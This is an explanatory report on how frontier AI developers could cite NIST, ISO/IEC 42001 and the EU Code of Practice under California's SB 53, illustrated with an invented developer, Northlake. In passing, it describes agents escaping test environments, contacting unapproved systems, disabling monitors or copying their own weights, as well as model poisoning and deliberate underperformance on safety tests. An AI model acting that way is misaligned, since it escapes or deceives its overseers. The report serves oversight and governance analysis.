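> We apply Manage 2.4 of the NIST AI RMF 1.0 (January 2023) to every frontier model that runs as an agent inside Northlake, including during training. We halt an agent if it contacts a system outside its approved list, copies model weights or disables a monitor. The security duty officer can order a halt at any hour without asking the research team. A halt cuts the agent's network access and stops its computing jobs within five minutes. We rehearse this every March and September and record how long the halt takes. We cannot halt copies of our models that customers run on their own hardware.

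A reader of the bare citation learns only that Northlake has some shutdown procedures. The longer version identifies the mechanism, the person responsible and the events that trigger a halt. It also discloses a gap that a reader could not have guessed from the word "align." If the Attorney General obtained the rehearsal records and found that a halt took twenty minutes, Northlake would have trouble arguing that it had complied with its framework.

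The longer account still doesn't show that five minutes is fast enough. NIST sets no time limit, and an agent could do a great deal of damage in five minutes. Under Manage 2.4, the Generative AI Profile suggests setting criteria for deactivation, among other actions, but those criteria are supposed to reflect the organization's own risk tolerance, so Northlake has to choose a time limit and defend it.

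Newer guidance would help Northlake with the details. After agents escaped from test environments in the summer of 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which sets out ten voluntary practices for companies that train or evaluate highly capable agents. It recommends mechanisms to rapidly block, contain or terminate an agent, drills for using them, and a check on containment before agents resume work. It also refers throughout to specific elements of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, so Northlake could use those references to connect its shutdown procedure to its ordinary security program.

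The practices could also commit Northlake to more than the state laws require. NIST, NSA and CISA define a control incident as significant uninstructed action by an agent that compromises the operator's policies, controls or security measures, whether or not it affects anyone outside the company. California's rule on loss of control applies only when there is death or bodily injury. One of the ten practices is notifying the government, though whether it applies may depend on the incident's severity. If Northlake chose to adopt the definition and promise to follow that practice, it could have to report an escape even where SB 53 would not require it to. This is one of the few ways the standards clause could change what a company does.

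Northlake would also have to keep the account up to date. NIST plans to revise SP 800-61, its general guide to incident response, and to explore resources for model developers, following a May 2026 workshop with more than 400 participants. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) summarizes the workshop.

### National standards from other countries

Neither statute has the word "American" or "federal" before "national standards," so on the plain text a standard from Britain's or Japan's national body would qualify. A developer could argue that the legislature left the term open because frontier developers work in many countries. An opponent could argue that a state legislature writing "national standards" next to "international standards" most naturally meant American ones. The broader reading is probably the better one, because the clause requires a description and a reader loses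 nothing if the developer describes a useful foreign standard.

A foreign standard could still be a poor choice. China's national standard on the security of generative AI services, for example, deals largely with training data and prohibited content. A developer could follow it completely and have no protection against a model that helps someone build a weapon. The Attorney General's staff would also find it hard to check a standard available only in a language they cannot read.

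National bodies often republish international standards under their own numbers. The British edition of ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard on managing AI, is a British Standard with the same content. A developer could therefore cite one text as both a national and an international standard. Doing so might satisfy a strict reader of the law, but it would add nothing to the developer's safety practices.

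## International standards and ISO/IEC 42001

The most obvious international standard for a developer to cite is ISO/IEC 42001, which specifies how an organization should manage its work on AI. Unlike NIST's AI RMF, it contains requirements, so an outside auditor can certify that a company meets them. But because it is a management-system standard, a developer could meet every requirement and still release a dangerous model.

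### How ISO and IEC make standards

The members of ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are national standards bodies and committees. The two organizations share a committee on information technology, JTC 1, whose subcommittee 42 (SC 42) writes their AI standards. Diab, who chairs SC 42, describes the voting rule as "one country one vote." National bodies comment on successive drafts, and a final draft passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members that vote are in favor and no more than a quarter of all votes are against.

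The process is slow. SC 42 set up an advisory group on an AI management standard in October 2019 and approved the project plan for 42001 a year later, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024). Voting on the final draft of ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023) ran from 6 October to 1 December 2023, and ISO and IEC published the standard that month. OpenAI released GPT-3 a few months before SC 42 approved the project plan and GPT-4 nine months before the standard was published.

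ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025) counts 49 participating countries, 26 observers and more than 800 experts. The United States provides the chair and the committee manager, while people from Ireland, Japan, China, Britain and several other countries lead working groups. China has 155 expert registrations in SC 42 and experts in every working group, according to 王 and 曹's (2026) Chinese state media report, *我国牵头推动全球首个生成式人工智能治理国际标准提案*. One person can account for several registrations. Extra experts don't give a country more votes, but they probably give it more influence, because experts write the drafts.

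Other organizations take part without voting. ISO lists Consumers International, the European Trade Union Confederation and the TIC Council, a trade association for testing and certification companies. Those companies have a commercial interest in standards that require auditors. AI companies can send experts through their national bodies, and OpenAI says in *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* that it participates in SC 42. A developer may therefore cite a standard that its staff helped to write, although no company could easily control a text that dozens of countries vote on.

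### Paying to check a citation

NIST's publications are free, but ISO and IEC sell most of theirs, and the sales help fund the standards system. The 51-page ISO/IEC 42001 is priced in Swiss francs (ISO/IEC, 2023). Free previews include the definitions and early clauses but not Annex A, which contains the controls a developer is most likely to cite. ISO and IEC do make some standards free, and in April 2023 SC 42 supported a request to do so for its terminology standard, ISO/IEC 22989.

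The price is trivial for an Attorney General's office, though it will put off some journalists and members of the public. Copyright is probably the bigger obstacle. The notice in ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023), the published text of 42001, forbids posting any part of it online without written permission. A developer publishing a full mapping would have to get permission or paraphrase each requirement, and readers without a copy could not tell whether the paraphrases were fair. A critic trying to show that a developer had misdescribed a control would have the same difficulty, although copyright law usually allows short quotations.

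### ISO/IEC 42001 step by step

Suppose Northlake, the invented developer, decides to adopt 42001. It would have to do roughly the following.

1. Northlake decides which parts of the company the management system covers and documents the decision (clause 4.3).
2. Top management adopts an AI policy, with commitments to meet applicable requirements and to keep improving the system (5.2), and assigns responsibilities (5.3).
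3. Northlake sets criteria for distinguishing acceptable risks from unacceptable ones (6.1.1) and assesses its AI risks against them (6.1.2).
4. It assesses how its AI systems could affect individuals, groups and societies (6.1.4).
5. It chooses measures to treat the risks, which the standard calls controls, and compares them with the 38 reference controls in Annex A to make sure it hasn't overlooked one it needs (6.1.3).
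6. It writes a statement of applicability, which lists the necessary controls and justifies including or excluding each one.
7. It audits the management system internally (9.2), using its own staff or a contractor.
8. Top management reviews the results at planned intervals (9.3), and Northlake corrects whatever has gone wrong (10.2).

The first step matters because Northlake could limit the scope to its customer chatbot and leave out the team that trains new models. ISO/IEC defines "organization" as only the part of a larger entity that is within the scope, and "top management" as the people who direct that part. The head of the chatbot division could therefore adopt the AI policy and carry out the management review without involving Northlake's chief executive.

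The third step is also up to Northlake. Like Map 1.5 of the AI RMF, the standard requires risk criteria but does not supply any. The Annex A controls are similar. Control A.6.2.4, for example, requires an organization to define and document how it verifies and validates an AI system and to specify criteria for using those measures, but it does not prescribe a test or a passing score.

The impact assessment is the step most clearly connected to catastrophic risk, since a model that helped someone release a pathogen would affect whole societies. But Northlake has to think of that scenario itself. Clause 4.1 requires every organization to determine whether climate change is a relevant issue, but the standard has no equivalent instruction about weapons or loss of control.

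The statement of applicability would probably be the most useful of these documents to an outsider. If Northlake had excluded the control on communicating incidents, the statement would show the exclusion and the reason for it. But the standard does not require Northlake to publish the statement, and companies often treat such documents as confidential.

### What an auditor checks

Northlake can follow 42001 without being certified. If it wants a certificate, it hires a certification body. The auditors first read Northlake's documents, then interview staff and sample records to test whether staff follow them. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general rules for certifying management systems, the auditors return at least once a year and the certificate lasts up to three years.

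ISO/IEC 42006, a standard from July 2025, adds requirements for bodies that certify against ISO/IEC 42001, including specialized knowledge of AI. Accreditation bodies assess these certifiers.

Suppose Northlake's risk criteria state that it will delay any model that completes more than 20% of a set of difficult virology tasks. An auditor finds that a model completed 26% and that Northlake released it on schedule, with no record of an exception. The auditor should report a nonconformity, which Northlake would have to correct to keep its certificate. If Northlake had set the limit at 30%, releasing the same model on schedule would have met its criteria. The auditor could ask why Northlake chose 30%, but ISO/IEC 42001 provides no figure to compare it with.

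An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate means that the management system within the stated scope met the standard's requirements when the auditors visited. It does not certify any model. Certification of products and services follows a different standard, ISO/IEC 17065, and ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 notes that ISO/IEC 42006 can form part of a scheme for certifying them.

### Anthropic's certificate

Anthropic (2025) announced on 13 January 2025 that it had obtained certification under ISO/IEC 42001, and described itself as one of the first frontier labs to do so. Schellman Compliance, which is accredited by the ANSI National Accreditation Board, issued the certification.

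According to the announcement, the certification provides "independent validation" that Anthropic has a comprehensive framework to identify, assess and mitigate potential risks. The listed elements include policies, defined responsibilities, transparency measures, and testing to verify that systems behave as intended. An audit under 42001 checks whether the company has a process for testing and follows it, so the certification does not mean that Schellman checked how Claude behaves.

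The announcement does not give the certificate's scope but directs readers to Anthropic's Trust Center, where the certificate is available. Anyone relying on the certificate would need to check there whether its scope includes training new models and Anthropic's internal use of them, since item 10 of the statutory list concerns internal use. The original audit took place before 42006 existed, so the auditors worked without its specialized rules, although later audits may have applied them.

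Anthropic's Transparency Hub, updated in July 2026, still lists the certification, but Anthropic describes its capability thresholds elsewhere, under the Responsible Scaling Policy. Those thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research and development. Anthropic's framework for SB 53, the Frontier Compliance Framework, is also a separate document, with its own tiers for evaluating models.

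The certificate can't show whether a Claude model has crossed any of these thresholds. Anthropic has released several generations of Claude since January 2025, and ISO/IEC 42001 does not require a new certificate for each one. Two models could fall under the same certificate even if one were far more dangerous than the other, as long as Anthropic followed its procedures for both.

The certificate is reasonable evidence for item 9, on internal governance, because outside auditors have confirmed that Anthropic assigned responsibilities and reviews its own performance. It is weaker evidence for item 5, on using third parties to assess catastrophic risks and mitigations, because the auditors assessed the management system rather than the models. Anthropic also lists groups that have tested the models, such as METR and the UK AI Security Institute.

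### Related standards

Four other ISO/IEC documents often appear alongside 42001.

| Standard | Subject | Can a developer get certified? | Items it could best support |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 23894 (2023) | Guidance on managing AI risk | No | 2, 3 |
| ISO/IEC 42005 (2025) | Guidance on assessing an AI system's impact | No | 2, 4 |
| ISO/IEC 42006 (2025) | Requirements for bodies that certify against 42001 | No; it applies to certifiers | None directly |
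| ISO/IEC 27001 | Requirements for managing information security | Yes | 7, 8 |

ISO/IEC 23894 and 42005 can help a developer carry out steps that 42001 leaves open. Both are guidance, so readers learn little from a citation of 42005 unless the developer also states which impacts it considered and whether the assessment ever delayed a release.

ISO/IEC 27001 is the oldest and best known of the four. It belongs to a family of information security standards that also includes ISO/IEC 27002, a guide to the controls. It suits item 7 because thieves use many of the same methods to steal model weights as to steal any other valuable file. As with 42001, the company sets the scope, so readers can't assume that a certificate covers the servers that store unreleased weights. Even if it does, the standard doesn't specify which attackers a developer must be able to stop, and a certified developer may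 be able to stop ordinary criminals but not a foreign intelligence service.

### Drafts on testing models

SC 42 is also writing a series of standards on testing AI systems, numbered 42119. These are closer to item 2 than anything in 42001, but most of the relevant parts are unfinished.

Part 2 has been published and applies an existing series of software-testing standards to AI (ISO/IEC, 2025). Part 3, on verification and validation, had reached a final draft (ISO/IEC, *Artificial intelligence*, 2026).

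ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 7* covers red teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail or do harm. It explains how to identify risks, choose attack methods and plan an assessment. SC 42 registered the project in April 2025, and DIN, Germany's national standards body, still lists it as a work item in *Artificial intelligence*.

The draft most relevant to frontier models is Part 8, which Singapore presented at an SC 42 meeting in April 2026. IMDA and EnterpriseSG's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026) describes it as the first international standard for testing generative AI, covering benchmarks and red teaming, and says it should make results easier to reproduce and compare. That would be an improvement, because developers now choose their own tests, so it is hard to tell whether two companies' results mean the same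 thing.

However, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 8* has a narrower scope than Singapore's description suggests. It covers prompt-based systems that take in text and produce text, so it may leave out much of what matters about agents that run code, browse the web and control other software. The risk of a model escaping its developer's control arises mostly with such agents. The draft was still at an early stage, as an approved work item.

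Parts 2, 3, 7 and 8 are all technical specifications, which ISO and IEC use when a subject is still developing or countries do not yet agree enough for a full International Standard. Technical specifications probably still count as "international standards" under the standards clause, because international bodies approve both types of document, although a strict reader could object that they do not.

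China is leading work on another draft, which gives guidance on the risks of generative AI. 王 and 曹 mention deepfakes and model poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts what a model learns. Most deepfakes fall outside the statutory definition of catastrophic risk, but poisoning could meet it if, for example, an attacker planted a hidden instruction that later caused a model to carry out a serious cyberattack.

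None of these projects sets a capability threshold for a frontier model, and SC 42's longer-term plans don't indicate that one is coming soon. In the 2025 business plan, one working group listed a "potential AGI related topic" (artificial general intelligence) among its ideas for five or more years ahead.

OpenAI wants other institutions to help fill the gap. It helped found the Appia Foundation, which plans to turn international standards into practical criteria that third parties can assess, and which OpenAI hopes will supply a "missing trust layer." In September 2026, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* went further and called for a mechanism to produce complementary national and international standards for frontier AI. OpenAI has an interest in shaping the rules, but its proposals suggest that a leading developer doesn't think citing today's standards is enough.

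### Should a developer rely on 42001?

A good reason to rely on 42001 is that an outside auditor can check whether a company follows it. Neither state requires an outside audit, and Bonta's allegations against OpenAI suggest that even a subpoena may not produce the internal records an enforcer needs. A certification auditor sees internal records every year without a lawsuit. If Northlake skipped one of its emergency rehearsals, the auditor might well find out before the state did.

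However, Northlake chooses and pays the auditor, and the public normally sees the certificate but not the findings. An auditor that does poor work can lose its accreditation, which gives it a reason to be careful but doesn't remove the conflict of interest. The best evidence on whether certified companies perform better comes from older management-system standards.

Many auditors and corporate customers also already know how to read the standard, because it has the same clause structure as ISO's standards on quality, security and privacy. But readers who don't know what a management-system standard is may take "ISO-certified AI" to mean that the AI is safe. The European standards body CEN adopted the text unchanged in March 2026, and the national bodies of 34 countries had until September to give it the status of a national standard. This adoption is separate from the harmonised standards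 that support the EU's AI Act.

Critics can fairly call ISO/IEC 42001 generic. ISO/IEC intends it for any organization that provides or uses AI, so a small online shop with a chatbot would follow the same clauses as a company training the world's most capable model. Danish Standards' *ISO/IEC 42001* explains that the standard provides a way to manage AI risks across an organization and does not cover the details of specific AI applications.

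A defender could reply that 42001 has lasted because it sets no capability threshold. A threshold that SC 42 wrote into the project plan in 2020 would have been badly out of date by publication in 2023. On this view, 42001 only needs to supply the management process, because developers are free to add more specific methods and item 2 requires them to publish thresholds anyway.

This is a good defense of using 42001 as one part of a framework, but on this account the standard contributes nothing to the thresholds. A developer that used only 42001 to address the standards clause would have incorporated an international standard under almost any reading of the law, but it would still be making its most important safety decisions entirely on its own judgment.

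The objection about scope is easier to answer, because the developer can fix the problem itself. Northlake could extend the scope to every team that trains, tests or uses frontier models, and publish the scope and the statement of applicability. It could also use clause 4.2, under which an organization decides which requirements of interested parties its management system will address. If Northlake counted its frontier AI framework's commitments among those requirements, auditors would have grounds to check each year whether it was keeping them. This would be a voluntary version of some of the outside checking that California's legislature dropped from SB 53.

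## Whether the EU Code of Practice counts as a standard

The EU Code of Practice covers much of what ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's final documents leave open, including capability thresholds and loss of control. A developer with nothing to cite under item 2 will probably find it the most useful document available. However, the Code may not count as a standard, because no standards body approved it and it is meant to help companies comply with a European law.

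### Who wrote the Code and who signed it

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of the most advanced general-purpose models, who must assess and reduce "systemic risks," meaning large-scale risks specific to such models. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations. This is a tenth of California's threshold, so the European duties can reach models trained with less computation.

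Thirteen independent experts drafted the Code, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). Nine of them wrote the Safety and Security chapter, in working groups chaired by Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake. The other two chapters, on transparency and copyright, have little to do with catastrophic risk. The European Commission, the EU's executive, appointed the experts, who revised the text over nine months in response to comments from AI companies, civil society groups and other experts. Zacherl's *Code of Practice* (2025), an unofficial copy kept by one of the vice-chairs, reproduces the final version of 10 July 2025.

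Article 56 of the AI Act provides for codes of this kind. The Commission's AI Office and the AI Board, which represents the member states, assess whether a code covers the Act's duties and publish their conclusion. The Commission may also give a code "general validity" across the EU through an implementing act, according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu. The Commission and the Board have confirmed that this Code is adequate, but the Commission does not appear to have given it general validity.

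The Code is voluntary. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission promises signatories less administrative work and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance in other ways. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, adds that signatories can expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines. However, following the Code is not conclusive evidence that a company complies with the EU AI Act.

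In September 2026 the Commission listed 21 companies that had signed all three chapters, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported a longer list in August 2025, and the Commission does not explain the difference. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, saying that other parts of the Act and the Code were "profoundly detrimental to innovation," according to The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Meta declined to sign. Of the five companies Brookings names as subject to SB 53, four signed the whole Code and one signed none of it.

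### Which category it fits

The Code is not a national standard, even in the loose sense that probably covers NIST's AI RMF, because the EU is not a nation and the Commission is not a national agency.

One argument for calling the Code an international standard is that the AI Act applies in 27 countries. Under Article 56(1) of the Act, which INNOQ's *Article 56* reproduces, the AI Office must also take "international approaches" into account when it facilitates a code.

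SB 53 offers some further support. When California's Department of Technology reviews the law's definitions, it must consider "thresholds used in international standards" for managing catastrophic risk, according to the text in AGORA. The definitions depend on computing power and revenue. ISO/IEC 42001 contains no threshold of either kind, but the AI Act has one for computing power. The legislature may therefore have used "international standards" broadly enough to include European rules, or it may just have been leaving room for standards that did not exist yet.

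The Code's wording is evidence against this view. In one recital, which Zacherl reproduces, signatories acknowledge that they might use international standards wherever these overlap with the chapter. That would be odd if the chapter were an international standard. The chapter's chairs and vice-chairs wrote that it "can be a starting point for global standards," which suggests that they didn't think they had written one. No national bodies voted on the text, whereas they do vote on ISO and IEC standards.

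The Code more plausibly counts as "industry-consensus best practices." AI companies commented on several drafts, and most of the companies likely to be subject to SB 53 then agreed to follow the final version. The Code's glossary defines a best practice as one that providers of the most advanced models accept as the best way to assess and mitigate systemic risks. A practice that four of the five leading developers have promised to follow arguably meets that definition.

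One good objection is that companies had regulatory reasons to sign, so a signature is weak evidence that a company thinks the practices are the best ones. Google signed while warning that parts of the AI Act could have unintended consequences, and the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign, according to Bertuzzi. A second good objection is that the Code often requires "state-of-the-art" methods, and its glossary defines the state of the art as going "beyond best practice." By its own definitions, parts of the Code are more demanding than what the industry generally accepts.

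On balance, "industry-consensus best practice" is the better label for the Code, because whether it applies depends on what developers accept and not on which body approved the text, though it fits some provisions better than others. Northlake, the invented developer, could avoid most of the argument by citing the Code by name and relying on ISO/IEC 27001 for its international standard. Under the description reading of the standards clause, the label hardly matters, because Northlake would only have to describe accurately what it took from the Code.

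### What signatories must do

Suppose Northlake signs the Safety and Security chapter and wants to release a new model in Europe. It writes a Safety and Security Framework, which resembles a frontier AI framework, and gives the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approving it. The document must forecast when Northlake will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier its models have reached so far.

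Northlake then identifies the model's systemic risks. It must always consider four:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents;
- loss of control over the model;
- large-scale cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation, such as using personalized deception to change the beliefs of large populations.

Northlake also has to look for other risks, such as those to critical infrastructure. For each risk, it writes scenarios of how the harm could happen, tests the model, and estimates how likely and severe the harm would be. The testers must try to bring out the model's full abilities and be at least as skilled as the people who might misuse it. The Code suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most tests.

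Next, Northlake decides whether the risks are acceptable. For each of the four listed risks, it defines measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities, including at least one tier the model has not reached. It must justify these tiers and add a safety margin for weaknesses in its tests and improvements in the model after testing. It may go ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable.

An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor would check whether Northlake kept to its earlier limit of 20% on a set of virology tasks. Under the Code, Northlake would also have to explain to the AI Office why a model at 20% was acceptable, and a model that scored 19% might fail once Northlake applied its safety margin. The Code does not set a figure either, so Northlake would still choose the number, but someone outside the company could question its reasons.

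The security duties are more concrete. Northlake must state which attackers it intends to stop, and these must include a group roughly comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. ISO/IEC 27001 leaves that choice to the company. Northlake must also guard against insiders, including an AI model trying to copy its own weights. The Code lists specific measures, such as keeping a register of every device that stores the weights, but Northlake may substitute others that achieve the same objective.

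By the time the model goes on sale, Northlake normally has to give the AI Office a Model Report. The report contains Northlake's reasons for proceeding, its test results, and at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. For its most capable models, Northlake updates the report at least every six months, with some exceptions.

Northlake must also assign responsibility for overseeing systemic risk, managing it, monitoring that work and checking that it is adequate. One approved way is to have an executive who monitors risk but does not run research or product development. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report on how to interpret these duties, notes that they reflect best practices from other safety-critical industries. That is a good reason to adopt them, but it doesn't prove that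 AI developers already agree on them.

### The Code beside SB 53

The table pairs each item in California's list with the closest part of the Safety and Security chapter. A "measure" is a numbered provision within one of the chapter's ten commitments.

| SB 53 item | Closest part of the Code | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Standards | Measure 7.3 | The Code covers only how far security measures align with standards or other guidance |
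| 2. Capability thresholds | Measure 4.1 | The Code requires measurable tiers, a justification and a safety margin |
| 3. Mitigations | Commitment 5 | Under the Code, mitigations must withstand deliberate attempts to defeat them |
| 4. Review before deployment or extensive internal use | Measures 4.2 and 7.2 | Signatories may proceed only if they find the risks acceptable |
| 5. Third parties | Appendix 3.5 | The Code requires independent outside testing, with two exceptions |
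| 6. Updating the framework | Measure 1.3 | Both have yearly reviews; California requires public reasons for material changes |
| 7. Security of model weights | Commitment 6 | The Code specifies attackers and protective measures, but exempts some weaker models |
| 8. Critical safety incidents | Commitment 9 | The Code covers more kinds of harm |
| 9. Internal governance | Commitment 8 | The Code lists four responsibilities to assign |
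| 10. Internal use | Parts of Commitments 1, 4 and 6 | California requires a separate account of this risk |

Nine of the ten items have a reasonably close counterpart in the Code, if its scattered provisions on internal use are counted. The exception is item 1, the standards clause. Except on security, the Code doesn't require signatories to explain how they use international standards, so Northlake couldn't satisfy item 1 by copying out its European framework. It could do so by explaining in its Californian framework how it uses the Code.

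The Code is usually more demanding than SB 53. For example, a developer can argue that SB 53 does not require it to use third-party testers at all. The Code, however, requires Northlake to arrange independent testing unless the new model is similar to one it has already shown to be safe, or it searches early and finds no qualified evaluator.

The Code's requirement to use state-of-the-art methods also changes over time. If researchers find a better way to detect a model that deliberately underperforms on safety tests, Northlake may have to adopt it even though the Code's text has not changed. SB 53 has no such rule, so a developer could keep accurately describing an old method for years, provided that it followed its own framework and reviewed it annually.

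Harmful manipulation falls mostly outside SB 53. Suppose a Northlake model could convince millions of people of a false story about an election. Northlake would have to assess this as a systemic risk in Europe, but California's definition of catastrophic risk would cover it only if the deception could lead to one of the listed kinds of incident. Otherwise, Northlake could use the Code's method to test persuasion and leave the results out of its Californian framework.

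SB 53 requires more public disclosure than the Code. Documents under the Code are mainly for the AI Office, which receives them unredacted and in confidence. Signatories publish only summaries, and only where necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk. Under SB 53, a large frontier developer must publish the framework itself, apart from permitted redactions. A company that published only its European summary might therefore not comply with SB 53.

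California and the Code also treat internal use differently. California requires large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The Code's duties apply throughout a model's life and include lighter tests during development, but signatories must complete the full risk assessment only before they put the model on the market or after certain later changes. A powerful model that Northlake used internally for a year might therefore get closer attention under item 10 than under the Code.

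The rules on security and incidents also differ. The Code exempts a model from its security commitment if the model is less capable than one that anyone can already download, but item 7 has no exemption of this kind. California's usual deadline for reporting an incident is 15 days and New York's is 72 hours, while the Code's deadlines range from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to health or property.

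Signatories to the Code have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, whether or not anyone is hurt. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold but might well have met the Code's, although the OpenAI models involved were experimental.

### Harmonised standards and the presumption of conformity

A harmonised standard has more legal force in Europe than the Code. The European Commission asks one or more of the three European standards organizations (CEN, CENELEC and ETSI) to write it. The Commission then checks the finished standard against the law and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, as it explained in a reply to the European Ombudsman. That reference creates a presumption of conformity, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

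Under Article 40 of the AI Act, authorities presume that a company following a harmonised standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers. If Northlake followed one, the authorities would need a reason to find that it had broken the law. Following the Code gives Northlake a recognized way to show compliance, but not this presumption. The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.56*, a compliance vendor's summary, notes that companies may rely on an approved code until a harmonised standard is published. The Act therefore treats a code as a temporary substitute for a standard, which is another reason not to call the Code a standard.

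No harmonised standard for frontier models appears to exist yet. The European Commission linked its standardisation request to Articles 9 to 15 of the Act, which cover "high-risk" AI systems, such as those employers use to screen job applicants. These articles concern particular uses of AI, whereas the Code's safety chapter concerns the models themselves.

Even the work on high-risk systems is mostly unfinished. CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286, a quality management standard, on 12 July 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) calls it the first standard supporting the AI Act. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* reports that the standard became applicable on 14 October, after the Commission published a decision on it in the Official Journal.

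Other standards were still drafts. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) went to national members for comment in May, as did drafts on cybersecurity and logging. CEN-CENELEC plans to publish the cybersecurity standard, *prEN 18282*, in January 2027 and the logging standard, *prEN 18229-1*, in May 2027.

The delays have led to shortcuts. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a temporary measure under which a draft approved at the comment stage skips the usual formal vote, and the comments are held for the next edition. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission to be more open about how the AI standards are made.

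Lawmakers have postponed the duties for high-risk systems through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect in July (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The Commission also wants to cut the average time for writing a European standard from six years to four (The Brussels Times, *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*, 2026), though four years would still be slow for frontier AI.

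Northlake could justify citing EN 18286 under the standards clause much more easily than citing the Code, because recognized standards bodies adopted it. But like ISO/IEC 42001, EN 18286 is a management-system standard, so it would mainly support item 9 and add nothing to the thresholds. EN 18286 is more likely than the Code to pass a strict test of what counts as a standard, even though the Code covers catastrophic risk much more fully.

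### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's powers to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026, as part of a wider start to enforcement (EUbusiness, *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements*, 2026). According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

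European enforcement makes a citation of the Code more credible because the AI Office can compare a signatory's promises with its unredacted documents. California's Attorney General has no automatic access to those documents and may have to subpoena them.

The wording of a developer's Californian framework also determines whether the Code has any force in California. If Northlake writes "Northlake has signed the EU Code of Practice," it states a fact but promises nothing about its practices. If it writes "We follow every measure in the Safety and Security chapter," SB 53 requires it to do so. A late Model Report to the AI Office could then lead to a penalty in California as well as consequences in Europe.

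Northlake could limit this risk by adopting selected measures, or by using the Code's structure without promising to follow all of it, as OpenAI and xAI have done in different ways. OpenAI has also proposed treating a signature as compliance. That would require changing the law, because SB 53 allows deemed compliance through an outside document only for incident reporting.

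## Who decides what counts as industry-consensus best practice

Of the categories in the standards clause, the EU Code of Practice best fits "industry-consensus best practice," but neither state law specifies who decides what qualifies. A developer looking for such practices will mostly find documents that it and its competitors wrote or signed.

### "Industry," "consensus" and "best"

The relevant industry could be the five to eight companies that Brookings expects SB 53 to cover, or every company that builds AI models. The narrower meaning is probably right, because most AI companies have never had to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release. But in a group that small, a consensus can disappear when one or two companies change their minds.

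"Consensus" ordinarily means general agreement, not necessarily unanimity. The standards bodies ISO and IEC define it as general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned, and they also put the final draft to a vote. Companies can reach an industry consensus without voting, answering objections or consulting anyone outside the industry. There is also no official date on which a practice becomes industry consensus.

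A court probably wouldn't interpret the standards clause as requiring the formal procedure, because a document that had gone through that procedure would usually be a national or international standard already. The third category, industry-consensus best practices, would then add almost nothing to the first two.

"Best" could mean the most protective practice or the most common one. If seven of eight developers test a new model for two weeks before release and the eighth tests for two months, two weeks is the most common practice and two months is the most protective. The most natural reading is that a best practice is whatever the industry agrees is best, even if most companies don't do it yet. Under that reading, two months would be the best practice if all eight developers thought it was better. Such agreement is hard to prove, though, because companies rarely announce that they fall short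 of what they think is right.

### How one company's policy became an industry practice

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the idea of a frontier safety policy in 2023, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). In the basic design, a developer names the capabilities that would make a model dangerous, tests for them, and commits in advance to the safeguards it will need if a model has them. Anthropic published the first such policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy, that September, promising not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* also says that risk governance should be "exportable," presumably meaning that other companies could adopt it.

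OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published their own policies by May 2024, when sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. The signatories agreed to publish frameworks for managing severe risks, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they had set. Four more companies have since joined, but the text does not appear to have been revised.

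By December 2025, twelve of the twenty signatories had published a framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had not, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarized its existing governance practices, and Samsung's framework covers AI that runs on devices. If each published framework counted as a vote, twelve of twenty (60%) would fall short of ISO's two-thirds threshold. Agreement is much wider among the companies that matter most for the state laws, since all five that Brookings names as subject to SB 53 are among the twelve.

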